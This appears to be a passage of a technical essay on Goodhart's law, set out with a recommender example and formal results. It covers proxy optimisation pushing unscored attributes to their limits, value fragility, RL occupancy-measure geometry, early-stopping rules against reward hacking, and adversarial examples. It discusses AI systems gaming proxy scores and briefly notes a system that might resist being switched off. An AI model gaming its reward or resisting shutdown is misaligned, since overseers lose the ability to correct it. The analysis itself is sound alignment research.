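Neth objects that Theorem 2 describes what would happen if the lower limits were low enough, but they may not be. In his example, both lower limits are zero. Maximising happiness alone raises the total of happiness and beauty from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if both start at 3. Compactness holds in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one involves harm.

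He also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower bound. For example, 1/(1 + e<sup>−(x + y)</sup>) ranks states in the same order as the total x + y but always lies between 0 and 1. Every feasible state then has a utility above zero, and the set of feasible states is unbounded, so compactness fails even though maximising happiness is as much of a mistake as it was with x + y.

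Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that every state with the highest true utility has some unscored feature above its lower limit. By Theorem 1, the state with the highest proxy score then never has the highest true utility. *Actual Balance* requires that some unscored feature is now above its lower limit, and that every feasible state where that feature is at its lower limit is worse than the present state. Maximising the proxy must then leave people worse off than they are today.

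In his example, the best state with no beauty has a total of 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds when the world starts at 3 and 3, and fails when it starts at 2 and 2. Minimal Balance holds in both cases. Unlike compactness, both conditions depend only on how people rank states, so replacing the total with the bounded version does not affect either one.

Actual Balance is a stronger condition than necessary. In the recommender, a state with no diversity can still have a total of 17.3, and so can a state with no well-being, so a starting total of 16 fails the condition. Optimizing the proxy still lowers that total to 14.1. Since every unscored attribute goes to its limit under Theorem 1, it would be enough for the starting state to be better than every state in which all of them are at their limits.

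Actual Balance and Theorem 1 together imply harm almost immediately, so anyone who doubts the harm will doubt the condition. The condition is still useful because it turns a vague worry into a question we can argue about case by case, namely whether anything outside the score matters so much that no improvement in the score could make up for losing it. Variety in meals was probably such a thing for most of Stigler's readers, but a family that could not afford enough to eat would have been better off with his flour and beans.

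Neth defends the condition in general by suggesting that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded and that things are the way they are for some reason. This defense is more convincing for a school or a university department, which people have adjusted over many years, than for a new product whose neglected features may already be close to their limits.

### Changing the score along the way

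In the recommender, the proxy was a good guide until all four attributes reached 5. An attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so at the start a unit of budget spent on revenue or engagement adds seven times as much utility as one spent on diversity or well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that scoring the most sensitive attributes raises true utility near the starting state, as long as the system gives up unscored attributes only to gain scored ones. Without that restriction, the system could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe policy in the worst case would be to switch it off immediately.

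Another remedy is to hold the unscored attributes constant. If the designer has valued the scored attributes correctly, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. But the recommender at the top of the table has already used its whole budget, so it could not improve with diversity and well-being fixed at 7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore combine the two ideas. Someone repeatedly rewrites the score to cover the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds everything else constant. Under assumptions that include compactness, this leads to the best state.

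Neth replies that anyone who could measure the sensitivity of every attribute would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the cruder rule of stopping when true utility starts to fall and then looking for a better score. In the recommender, this would stop the process near the best total of 20. People would need to know only whether true utility was rising or falling, but that can be hard to judge when effects are delayed or something else is causing the decline. The rule also assumes that the system does not prevent people from switching it off.

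### Scores that leave nothing out

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines what can go wrong even when the score includes everything that matters. It studies trade-off proxies, which rise with every attribute that people care about but may weigh them differently than people do.

A trade-off proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues proved that, when the feasible region is bounded, some trade-off proxy leads every optimiser, in the limit of its power, to bring utility down to a given level or lower exactly when some point on the frontier has utility that low. In one of their examples, an AI system runs a restaurant and optimises for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some score that rises with both is highest when the restaurant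 serves as many meals as it can and satisfaction is as low as possible.

In the recommender, the worst points on the frontier have one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero. Suppose the score is twice the square of revenue plus the squares of the other three attributes, so that it rises with all four. Since the squares add up to at most 100, the score is at most 100 plus the square of revenue, and the system can reach the maximum of 200 only by setting revenue to 10 and the others to zero. The true total is then 10, which is worse than the 14.1 that resulted when the score left out two attributes.

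That score is unusual because it makes each extra unit of revenue worth more than the last. A more common mistake would be to use a weighted sum that counts revenue at twice its true value. Choosing by that sum gives a total of 18.9 out of 20. So a score can be badly wrong about one weight and do little damage, as long as each extra unit of an attribute uses more of the shared budget than the last.

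Errors in the objective do more harm when the budget is flat. Suppose the attributes themselves add up to at most 20, and people value the sum of their square roots. The best state again has 5 of each, with a utility of 8.9. If the designers approximate this by a plain sum and overrate revenue by 1%, the system puts all 20 units into revenue and utility falls by half. This is again a linear program, so a tiny difference in weights can determine the whole allocation.

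A complete score does give some protection. It can reach the lowest utility of any feasible state only if the region contains a state that is better than each of the others on at least one attribute and worse on at least one. Cross and colleagues consider such regions possible but not very natural. The recommender's region has no such state, because no other state is worse on any attribute than the one with every attribute at zero. No trade-off proxy can push the recommender's total below 10.

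Cross and colleagues also studied tests that compare a system's values with human values across many states. They first considered a finite world in which people rate every state below 1, the top of the scale. If the test allows a mismatch in even one state, a system that rates the worst state 1 can pass. In their example, two trains crash if both switches at a railway junction are turned. A system can match human ratings for the other three settings and still rate the crash as perfect. For a continuous world, they proved that such a system can pass any test that allows some mismatch on a small enough share of states, because the error can be a very narrow spike at the worst state.

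Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. The spiked function in their proof is not natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to agree well with human values. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible function. They suggest that simpler functions may be more likely, but add that the estimate could then be almost anything, depending on the measure of simplicity.

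The spike is dangerous because the tests limit how often the system is wrong but not how wrong it can be. If a score is within ε of the true utility at every state, maximising it loses at most 2ε of true utility. A spike also matters much less to a random search than to a directed one, which might climb straight to it. With 100 yes-or-no traits, the best of a million uniform draws has a chance of less than one in 10<sup>24</sup> of being the single state where the error lies.

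### Features that nobody cares about

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people care about every attribute by definition. Real options also have many features that nobody cares about, such as the number of commas in a contract. If most of the features that a search pushes to extremes are like this, the extremes may do no harm.

The reply that most features don't matter is weaker when more features move. Suppose people care about 20 of 1,000 independent unscored dimensions. Picking the best of a million random candidates can shift at most five dimensions by two standard deviations or more. If the 20 have no special connection with the score, the chance that any of them is among those five is about 10%. In the previous section's linear program with 1,000 variables, by contrast, at least 970 of the 990 ignored variables are at a limit. If people care about 20 of those 990, at least 19.6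 of the 20 will be at a limit on average.

The 20 may also be more at risk than the rest. People often spend money or effort to maintain the features they care about, so a system can save more by cutting those than by cutting something like commas, which take almost no money or effort.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that any future without detailed inheritance from human values would contain almost nothing of worth. He holds that losing any one of several features people care about, though not necessarily every one, would destroy all value. If a description of human values left out boredom, for example, the result might be one excellent experience repeated for ever. If it left out consciousness, nobody would be there to enjoy anything.

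In the recommender, this is a claim about the form of the utility function. If utility is the sum of the four attributes, losing two of them leaves 14.1 out of 20, but if it is their product, losing even one leaves zero. Human values probably have features of both, since people readily trade comfort against money but would not give up consciousness for any amount of either.

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace doubts that the usual examples are representative. In these examples, somebody writes down a description of value and leaves something out entirely, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system that has learned what faces look like has an imperfect impression of them, but most of what it identifies as faces would look very much like faces to her. She expects learned values to be wrong in this milder way.

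Her argument is strongest for typical outputs. One commenter on her post suggested looking instead at the image that a classifier scores as most cat-like, and quoted a report that optimising an image to excite a network's neurons tends to produce noise and nonsensical patterns. A system that models ordinary cats well can therefore still model the best one poorly. The translation models had the same problem, since sampling or a limited search produced usable sentences but exact maximisation often did not.

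The commenters John Wentworth and Rohin Shah disagreed about what "slightly wrong" means. Wentworth argued that two descriptions of value may seem close together to a person but be far apart in a machine's representation, or the reverse, and that nobody knows which measure of distance is right. Shah replied that machine learning is good at learning such measures, and predicted that vision models with richer data would learn nearly the same concept of a tree as people have. Wentworth accepted this for trees but not for values. He also wanted a way to verify the match, whereas Shah was predicting what would happen.

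Wentworth later sketched a more precise version. Near the best state, utility falls steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. If the constraints allow movement only in the flat directions, an error in the score does little harm. This usefully separates what people care about from which states the system can reach. A shared budget is worrying because it allows movement in the steep directions. A search that gains by lowering an attribute will keep lowering it no matter how much utility falls, because the score does not measure that loss.

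In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a formal argument for fragility. The closest he finds is that a slightly wrong utility function may track the true one among familiar options, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger space in which the two are no longer correlated. The highest-scoring option should then be about as good, on average, as a random point in that space. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

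A shared budget provides one such account, but with a different prediction. In the recommender, random states within the budget have an average total of about 13.6, so the state that maximises revenue and engagement, at 14.1, is only slightly better than random. The state that maximises the badly weighted score, at 10, is worse. In Neth's example with a lower limit of −100, the final state is almost as bad as the limits allow. "As good as random" is therefore about right in some cases and far too optimistic in others.

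Carlsmith also observes that the argument applies however small the difference in values is. If it implies that every AI system with slightly wrong values would be harmful, it seems to imply the same of most people, judged by each other's values. Two people who care about the same things in different proportions are trade-off proxies for each other. They mostly get along, but this could be because neither has the power to rearrange the whole world or because small differences in values do less harm than the argument implies.

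Grace argues that if no AI system takes over suddenly, people can keep adjusting AI systems, and the outcome depends on how fast they correct errors compared with how fast the systems gain influence. Companies and political processes already pursue goals that differ from what most people want, and laws and social pressure restrain them. Theorem 1 assumes that nobody intervenes, so it does not apply if people notice that something is disappearing and change the rules in time.

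In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith grants the fragility claim for systems that pursue long-term goals and optimise for them extremely hard. He argues that people should instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. These systems need to behave well only in the situations they meet, just as an image classifier can be useful without agreeing with people about every possible picture. If he is right, a system's values could contain many of the errors that Cross and colleagues describe without leading to disaster, because the system would not be searching the whole option space for the highest value. Carlsmith warns that such a system might still find a harmful strategy that its refusals don't cover, and that stranger motives make its behaviour in new situations harder to predict.

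## The geometry of optimal policies in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an option is a whole way of behaving, in which each choice affects later situations. Reward can depend on behaviour in complicated ways, but describing behaviour differently turns the search for the best behaviour into a linear program.

### Policies and occupancy measures

A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, or situation the system can be in. A deterministic policy gives one action in each state probability 1. Each action leads to a new state and earns a reward that depends on the action and the state it was taken in. The *return* is the total reward, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ is less than 1.

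Suppose the receptionist's lobby is either empty or has a visitor waiting. Each minute she either types or attends to the lobby. If the lobby is empty, a visitor will be waiting the next minute whatever she does. If a visitor is waiting, attending empties the lobby, while typing leaves the visitor waiting. The lobby starts empty, and γ is 1/2.

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

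η(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ<sup>t</sup> · P(state s and action a at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1, though some papers leave it out. The receptionist has four deterministic policies.

| Policy | Types, lobby empty | Attends, lobby empty | Types, visitor waiting | Attends, visitor waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always types | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Types only when the lobby is empty | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
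| Types only when a visitor is waiting | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Never types | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Multiplying each entry of a policy's occupancy measure by the reward for that state and action, then adding the results, gives the policy's expected return times 1 − γ, a factor that doesn't change the ranking. Return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, although it isn't linear in the policy. If the reward is 1 for each minute of typing, the first policy earns 1 and the second earns 2/3. A receptionist who types whenever the lobby is empty, and flips a coin when a visitor is waiting, earns 0.8, which is less than the average of those two returns, 0.83. Her occupancy measure is (0.6, 0, 0.2, 0.2), which is 40% of the first row plus 60% of the second, and 0.8 is the same mixture of their returns.

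The possible occupancy measures form a flat-sided region, because the time spent in each state must match the arrivals there. Here the region is a quadrilateral, and its corners are the four rows of the table. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners are always exactly the deterministic policies. By the corner theorem, every table of rewards therefore has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. When several corners tie for best, every mixture of them is also optimal, and *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) describes the resulting set as a face of the region.

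However, the reward has to be a fixed number for each state and action. In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic and Scherf (2025) discuss goals that are not linear in the occupancy measure, such as exploring widely or behaving in diverse ways. The best policy for such a goal can lie inside the region.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used this geometry to explain why optimising a proxy can help at first and do harm later. The true reward and the proxy are both lists of numbers, so each defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures. The angle θ between these directions, measured within the region's own dimensions, shows how much the two rewards differ. At 0° they rank all policies identically, and at 90° moving in the proxy's direction leaves the true return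 unchanged.

Steepest ascent moves in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the region, this is the proxy's direction, so the true return also rises if θ is below 90°. At a boundary, the path has to turn and follow it, and the true return may then rise or fall.

A walker trying to get as far north as possible meets a straight fence running 70° east of north. Following the fence north-eastwards still takes the walker 0.34 metres north per metre walked. If the direction that matters is 60° west of north, the walker gained half a metre in that direction per metre walked before the fence, but loses 0.64 metres per metre along it. If the direction that matters is only 10° west of north, the walker keeps gaining. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the proxy's gain per unit of movement never increases along the path. They conclude that later turns are more likely to lower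 the true return, and that a smaller angle θ between the proxy and true rewards makes such a drop less likely.

In the receptionist's case, suppose the firm scores only typing but values each minute of typing at 1 and each visitor attended to at 2. The angle is about 74°. If she starts by flipping a coin in both states, her true return is 0.90. Steepest ascent on the typing score raises the true return to about 1.01, at which point she always types when the lobby is empty. After that, she can type more only by attending to fewer visitors, which the firm doesn't score. The true return falls to 1.00 as the number of visitors she attends to falls to zero. This fall is small, but the best policy, typing only when the lobby is empty, has a true return of 1.33.

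### How often it fell

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such falls are in small simulated worlds. These included square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip over, branching trees, and worlds with random transitions between as many as 512 states. In each world, they drew two reward functions at random and set a random share of the values to zero. They used one as the true reward and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at a range of angles from it.

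For each proxy, they used two methods to compute the policies that result from increasing optimisation. One method gave the agent a bonus for acting randomly and gradually reduced it. The other made the agent increasingly favour the actions with the highest long-run value. Running each case under both methods produced 30,400 data points, and the true return fell from its peak in 19.3% of them.

Most of the falls were small. Karwowski and colleagues also varied one property of the random worlds at a time. Falls grew with the angle, but the fitted average fall at 90° was only about 3% of the gap between the worst and best policies. The number of states had no detectable effect, so adding dimensions did not by itself make the problem worse.

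In the other four fifths of cases, the true return never fell from its peak. Strong optimisation leads to a corner whenever there are no ties, so presumably many of these runs also ended close to one. Ending at a corner is therefore not enough to cause a fall. But even a true return that never falls can end far below what another policy would have achieved, and the experiment's measure of harm does not count that loss.

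The 19.3% also depends on how the researchers made the proxies. Mixing the true reward with a random one spreads errors over the whole environment, whereas a person who writes a proxy tends to leave out particular things. In a comment on the researchers' post about the paper, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that proxies usually fail in a different way. When the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people farmed snakes, and a proxy that had been reasonable for ordinary behaviour became useless. One of the researchers replied that the angle gives every state and action equal weight, so it can be large even between two rewards that agree on ordinary behaviour. That answers the objection to the theory, but it also suggests that the angles of real proxies could be large and hard to estimate.

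### When to stop

If the designers know only that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, the safe course is to stop before a step that could lower any reward function within that angle. Such a step makes an angle of more than 90° − θ with the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

[J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R₁‖.

Here J₁ is the proxy return, ηᵢ is the occupancy measure of πᵢ, and ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's direction within the region. The left-hand side is the proxy's gain per unit of movement, and ‖R₁‖ is its highest possible value. With θ at 60°, the rule stops the search when the gain drops below 87% of that maximum. The walker would stop at the fence, where the gain drops to 34%. Stopping there is right if the true direction is 60° west of north, but a serious mistake if it is 60° east, because following the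 fence would then have gained 0.98 metres in the true direction per metre walked.

In the experiments the rule prevented every fall. The average loss of true reward was about 10% in the random worlds, 20% in the trees, 30% to 41% in the ordinary grids and 44% in the cliff grids. Among the cases where full optimisation caused a fall, the fitted line shows that stopping early did better on average only when the fall exceeded about a fifth of the gap between the worst and best policies, and few falls were that large. A commenter on the post had predicted that the rule would stop too early to be useful. That looks too pessimistic for the random worlds, where the median loss was about 0.1%, and roughly right for the cliff grids.

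The later paper *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces the angle with a correlation, which is easier to estimate. Its method requires only that the proxy and the true reward be correlated across the situations that an existing policy encounters. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. The method subtracts from the proxy a penalty for moving the occupancy measure away from that of the existing policy. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model, optimising with this penalty gave a higher true reward than the existing policy, while optimising without it gave a lower one.

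Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead optimise for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation r. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the existing policy, and the new policy raises the proxy by g, they prove that

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The quantity χ² measures how far the occupancy measure has moved, and it is always at least g². The term r·g is the same shift that best-of-n sampling produces in a jointly normal feature. The other term penalizes movement beyond what the proxy gain requires. With r = 0.8 and g = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.8 if χ² is 1 and 0.2 if χ² is 2, but if χ² is 5, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.4. So a proxy gain is safest when the policy changes little else to obtain it. The guarantee covers only states and actions that the existing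 policy sometimes reaches, so it would not apply in a world with snake farms.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about limiting the optimiser. Under certain conditions, for any amount of information about the true reward, however small, some proxy with that much information improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

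These results describe searches over occupancy measures, but modern systems adjust the weights of a neural network. Milosevic and Scherf note that the relation between weights and occupancy measures is highly non-convex, so training may stop at a local optimum. Another commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent at all.

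### What is extreme about a corner?

With 1,000 states and ten actions in each, an occupancy measure has 10,000 entries, and at least 9,000 of them are zero at any corner. These zeros are nothing strange. A driver who stops at every red light and a driver who never stops both leave nine of the ten actions unused at each light.

Every deterministic policy is also optimal for some reward function, such as one that gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other action. We therefore learn almost nothing about how a policy behaves from knowing that it is a corner.

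As with the farm's fallow land, the direction in which an ignored feature moves depends on how it affects the score. If the firm rewards all typing, the best policy attends to no visitors, because attending to them takes time away from typing. If the firm rewards typing only when the lobby is empty, the best policy attends to every visitor, because that empties the lobby. Both policies are corners, and neither reward directly counts the visitors attended to.

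The score gives little reason to choose a policy exactly at a corner. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) shows that cutting the corners off the region reduces the payoff negligibly if the cuts are small. Language models can drift towards corners too. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training on tasks with checkable answers can concentrate a model's probability on very few words, but performance can also improve without this loss of variety. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that some common training algorithms cause the loss of variety and others largely avoid it.

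### Full force or none

Simulated robots provide a clearer case of extremes in an unscored feature. A robot chooses how hard to drive each motor, anywhere from −1 to 1, and designers often reward speed or progress without scoring force. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) found that trained agents often used mainly the two ends of this scale, which engineers call bang-bang control. Agents restricted to the two extremes generally did about as well on standard benchmarks as agents with the full range, under four different learning algorithms.

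This comes from a second linear problem, the choice of force at each moment, and not from policies being corners, since always using a force of 0.3 is also a deterministic policy. If force acts linearly on the robot's motion, the best force a maximises k·a − c(a), where k is the value of a little more force at that moment and c(a) is the score's penalty for using force a. With no penalty, the best force is 1 or −1 for any k other than zero. With k = 0.6, a penalty of |a| makes the best force 0, and a penalty of a² makes it 0.3.

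The experiments were consistent with this. When agents had to swing up a pole and balance it, with a penalty on force, they used extreme forces to swing it up and almost none to balance it. In other tasks, adding penalties made the motion gentler but sometimes reduced performance on the original reward. When rewards were rare, agents that could choose gentle forces learned to avoid the penalty by doing almost nothing, and never found the reward.

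Extreme actions are sometimes optimal. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026), the fastest way to bring a frictionless cart to rest near a target is full thrust in one direction, then full thrust in the other. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) starts learning with extreme actions and adds intermediate ones only where they appear to help. On real hardware, constant switching between extremes wears out parts, but simulated rewards usually include no penalty for this wear.

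How often agents use extremes also depends on the learning method. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the share of motor commands beyond 0.95 in either direction, which would be 5% if commands were uniformly random. For a humanoid in a U-shaped maze, this share was 92.3% with one method and 0.7% with another. In the hardest maze for a four-legged robot, it was 35.5% with the first method and 60.7% with the second.

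## Random sampling and directed search compared in the same space

Suppose a city council has to divide a fixed budget among 1,000 uses and ranks possible budgets only by the share spent on roads. The other 999 uses, from libraries to flood defences, are unscored dimensions. The council can draw budgets at random and keep the highest-scoring one, or use linear programming. The option space and the score are the same either way, so any difference in the result comes from the search method.

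### A budget with 1,000 uses

The council can draw a budget at random by representing the money as a line of length 1, cutting the line at 999 random points, and giving the first piece to roads, the next to libraries and so on. This makes every division of the money equally likely. Roads get more than a share t exactly when all 999 cuts fall outside the first stretch of length t, which happens with probability (1 − t)<sup>999</sup>.

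The average share for roads is 0.1%. A share above 1.4% occurs about once in 1.3 million draws, so the best of a million draws typically gives roads about 1.4%. This is 13 standard deviations above the average but far below the limit of 100%. The average shares for the other uses barely change. If the budget is $1 billion, libraries get $987,000 on average instead of $1 million.

A linear program gives the whole billion to roads and nothing to anything else.

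More random draws would hardly narrow the gap. The council would need about 600 million draws to find a budget that gives roads 2%, and about 5 × 10<sup>45</sup> to find one that gives them 10%. The size of the gap depends mainly on the number of uses.

| Number of uses | Average share for roads | Roads, best of a million | Average cut to each other use | Draws needed to give roads half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
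| 2 | 50% | 99.9999% | 99.9998% | 2 |
| 10 | 10% | 80% | 77% | 512 |
| 100 | 1% | 14% | 13% | 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 5 × 10<sup>300</sup> |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.14% | 0.13% | 10<sup>3010</sup> |

The linear program gives roads 100% of the money in every row, leaving nothing for the other uses. With two uses, random sampling does nearly the same. With ten, it still takes most of the money from the other uses, but with 1,000 it takes almost none. Extra dimensions therefore protect the ignored uses from random sampling but not from linear programming.

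### Why the corner is cheap to reach

The simplex method starts at a corner, for example the budget that gives everything to libraries. In this region an edge joins every pair of corners, so the method can reach the corner where roads get everything in one step, and it stops there.

Most linear programs need more steps, but not many more. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, according to *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025). Mathematicians have built problems on which almost every major version of the simplex method takes exponentially many steps, but these depend on very delicate arrangements of the numbers. Bach and Huiberts proved that if random noise of small size σ disturbs the data of a problem with d variables, some version of the method needs on average only about d<sup>11/4</sup>/√σ steps,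 ignoring logarithmic factors.

Results from OpenAI in November 2026 settled two older questions about these searches. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture proposed a limit on the number of edges needed to get from one corner of a flat-sided region to another. The limit was some polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints. OpenAI disproved this, so in some regions every route along the edges between certain corners is extremely long. OpenAI also found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which means that a polynomial bounds its number of arithmetic steps regardless of how large or precise the numbers in the problem are. A solver can therefore find a best point quickly even where walking along the edges would be slow.

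### What a directed search needs

The council's linear program relies on the council knowing the slope of the score and being able to set every line of the budget. The council knows the slope because each extra dollar for roads raises the score by the same amount and no other spending raises it.

A searcher who doesn't know the slope can often learn it. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 1,000 shares, and the council doesn't know the weights. Each random budget and its score give one equation for the weights, so 1,000 draws with exact scores are almost certain to determine all of them. The council could then choose the best corner directly. Best-of-n sampling with a million draws collects a thousand times as many scores as this requires, but uses them only to pick the highest-scoring budget drawn.

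A search can go far without working out the slope if it builds on its earlier results. Suppose the council starts with an equal split. In each trial, it picks two uses at random, moves all the money from one to the other, and keeps the change only if roads gain. After a million trials, roads have about 63% of the budget on average, compared with 1.4% for the best of a million independent draws. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on kinds of optimisation, makes the same point about filters, which accept some candidates and reject others. A filter has limited power because it runs only once, and natural selection is much more powerful because it filters repeatedly.

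Knowing the slope helps little without control over the variables. Suppose the council starts with an equal split and can change only ten of the 1,000 uses, one of which is roads. It can then give roads at most 1%, by cutting the other nine to zero. The best of a million draws gives roads more than that. Likewise, an employer who chooses among existing applicants can't set anyone's patience, however well the employer understands what produces a high typing score.

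Some scores also have no useful slope. If a budget scores 1 when it matches a secret list of figures exactly and 0 otherwise, the council can't learn from a failed guess where to look next. A directed search would then do no better than random guessing. Many real scores are in between, with a slope that is noisy or leads only to a local peak.

A slope learned from ordinary candidates may be wrong for extreme ones. Random budgets almost always allocate less than 1% to roads, so they provide no evidence about what happens when a city spends everything on roads. *Selection vs Control* notes that a search inside a model is only as good as the model, while people judge the outcome by its real consequences.

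### The bounded-search objection again

A directed search can get near an edge of the option space after examining very few options, contrary to the objection that real searches examine too little of the space. *Selection vs Control* describes Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, which compares searches by how small a part of the option space they hit. The best of a million random draws hits a target of about one part in a million. Budgets that give roads at least 99% make up one part in 10<sup>1998</sup> of the space, and the simplex method hits that target after visiting two corners.

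How strongly the objection applies to a particular system therefore depends on whether the system can tell which changes raise the score and on how many of the variables it controls. The objection is strong for an AI system that only picks among a few drafts, but much weaker for one that repeatedly revises a plan in response to a score.

### Small errors lie close to almost everything

Concentration of measure limits what random sampling can do, but it helps a directed search reach places where the score is wrong. Suppose each candidate again has 1,000 independent, normally distributed dimensions, measured in standard deviations, and the score is badly wrong in a region E that contains one candidate in a million.

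The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a limit on how far away this region can be. In the form that Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, use, it is

P(E<sub>ε</sub>) ≥ Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(P(E)) + ε).

Here E<sub>ε</sub> contains every point within distance ε of E, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Φ<sup>−1</sup> is −4.75 for a probability of one in a million and 2.33 for 99%. The difference is about 7.1, so at least 99% of candidates lie within 7.1 of E, whatever its shape. Two random candidates are about √2000, or 45, apart, so almost every candidate is much closer to an error than to another random candidate.

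The worst case for the searcher is a region with a flat boundary, such as all candidates whose patience is more than 4.75 standard deviations above average. Half of all candidates have to move at least 4.75 standard deviations to reach it, and no other region with the same probability requires half of them to move farther.

The number of dimensions is not in the formula, but it determines whether 7.1 is a short distance. In ten dimensions, two random candidates are about 4.4 apart, so a region 7.1 away is farther than a typical random candidate. In 100,000 dimensions, two random candidates are about 447 apart, so the same region is comparatively close.

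Making the errors rarer helps little against a directed search. If the region contains one candidate in 10<sup>30</sup> instead of one in a million, random sampling will never find it, but 99% of candidates are still within 13.8 of it, less than twice the distance for one in a million.

Nearness helps a search only if the search can find the right direction. If the region has a flat boundary and a random candidate takes a step of 7.1 in a random direction, the chance of landing in the region rises only from 1 in a million to about 1.8 in a million. The inequality shows that an error is close, but it doesn't guarantee that a search can reach it by following the slope of the score.

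### Adversarial examples

Researchers have used this argument to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The changes are often too small for people to notice.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere around it, of radius 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. Yet when the researchers used the slope of the network's error to move points along the inner sphere, they found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no mistakes.

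They also proved that if a classifier has accuracy p on a sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest mistake is at most about Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p)/√n. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10. Three kinds of network that they trained came close to the limit, so on this task the only way to make the networks much harder to fool was to make them more accurate.

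Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to more general data, including images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either mislabelled already or within a distance ε of an image with another label, with probability at least

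1 − U · e<sup>−πε²</sup> / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class, compared with a density of 1 for images with completely random pixels. (This form corrects a slip in the published theorem.) If U is 1, the formula gives 99.3% for a distance of 1. Two random images with 150,000 pixel values are about 158 apart.

### Real data are not spread like a sphere

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so photographs occupy an extremely small part of the space of possible images. This makes U enormous, and the bound may then guarantee nothing. Shafahi and colleagues illustrated this by enlarging pictures of handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that the best possible classifier is exactly as hard to fool on the enlarged pictures as on the originals, relative to their size, so repeating a feature does not count as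 adding dimensions.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a classifier can resist attack only if the data of at least one class lie almost entirely in a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the data of every class are concentrated in this way and the classes are well separated, a resistant classifier exists. Pal and colleagues point out that people are quite hard to fool with small changes to images, which suggests that a resistant classifier is possible for natural images.

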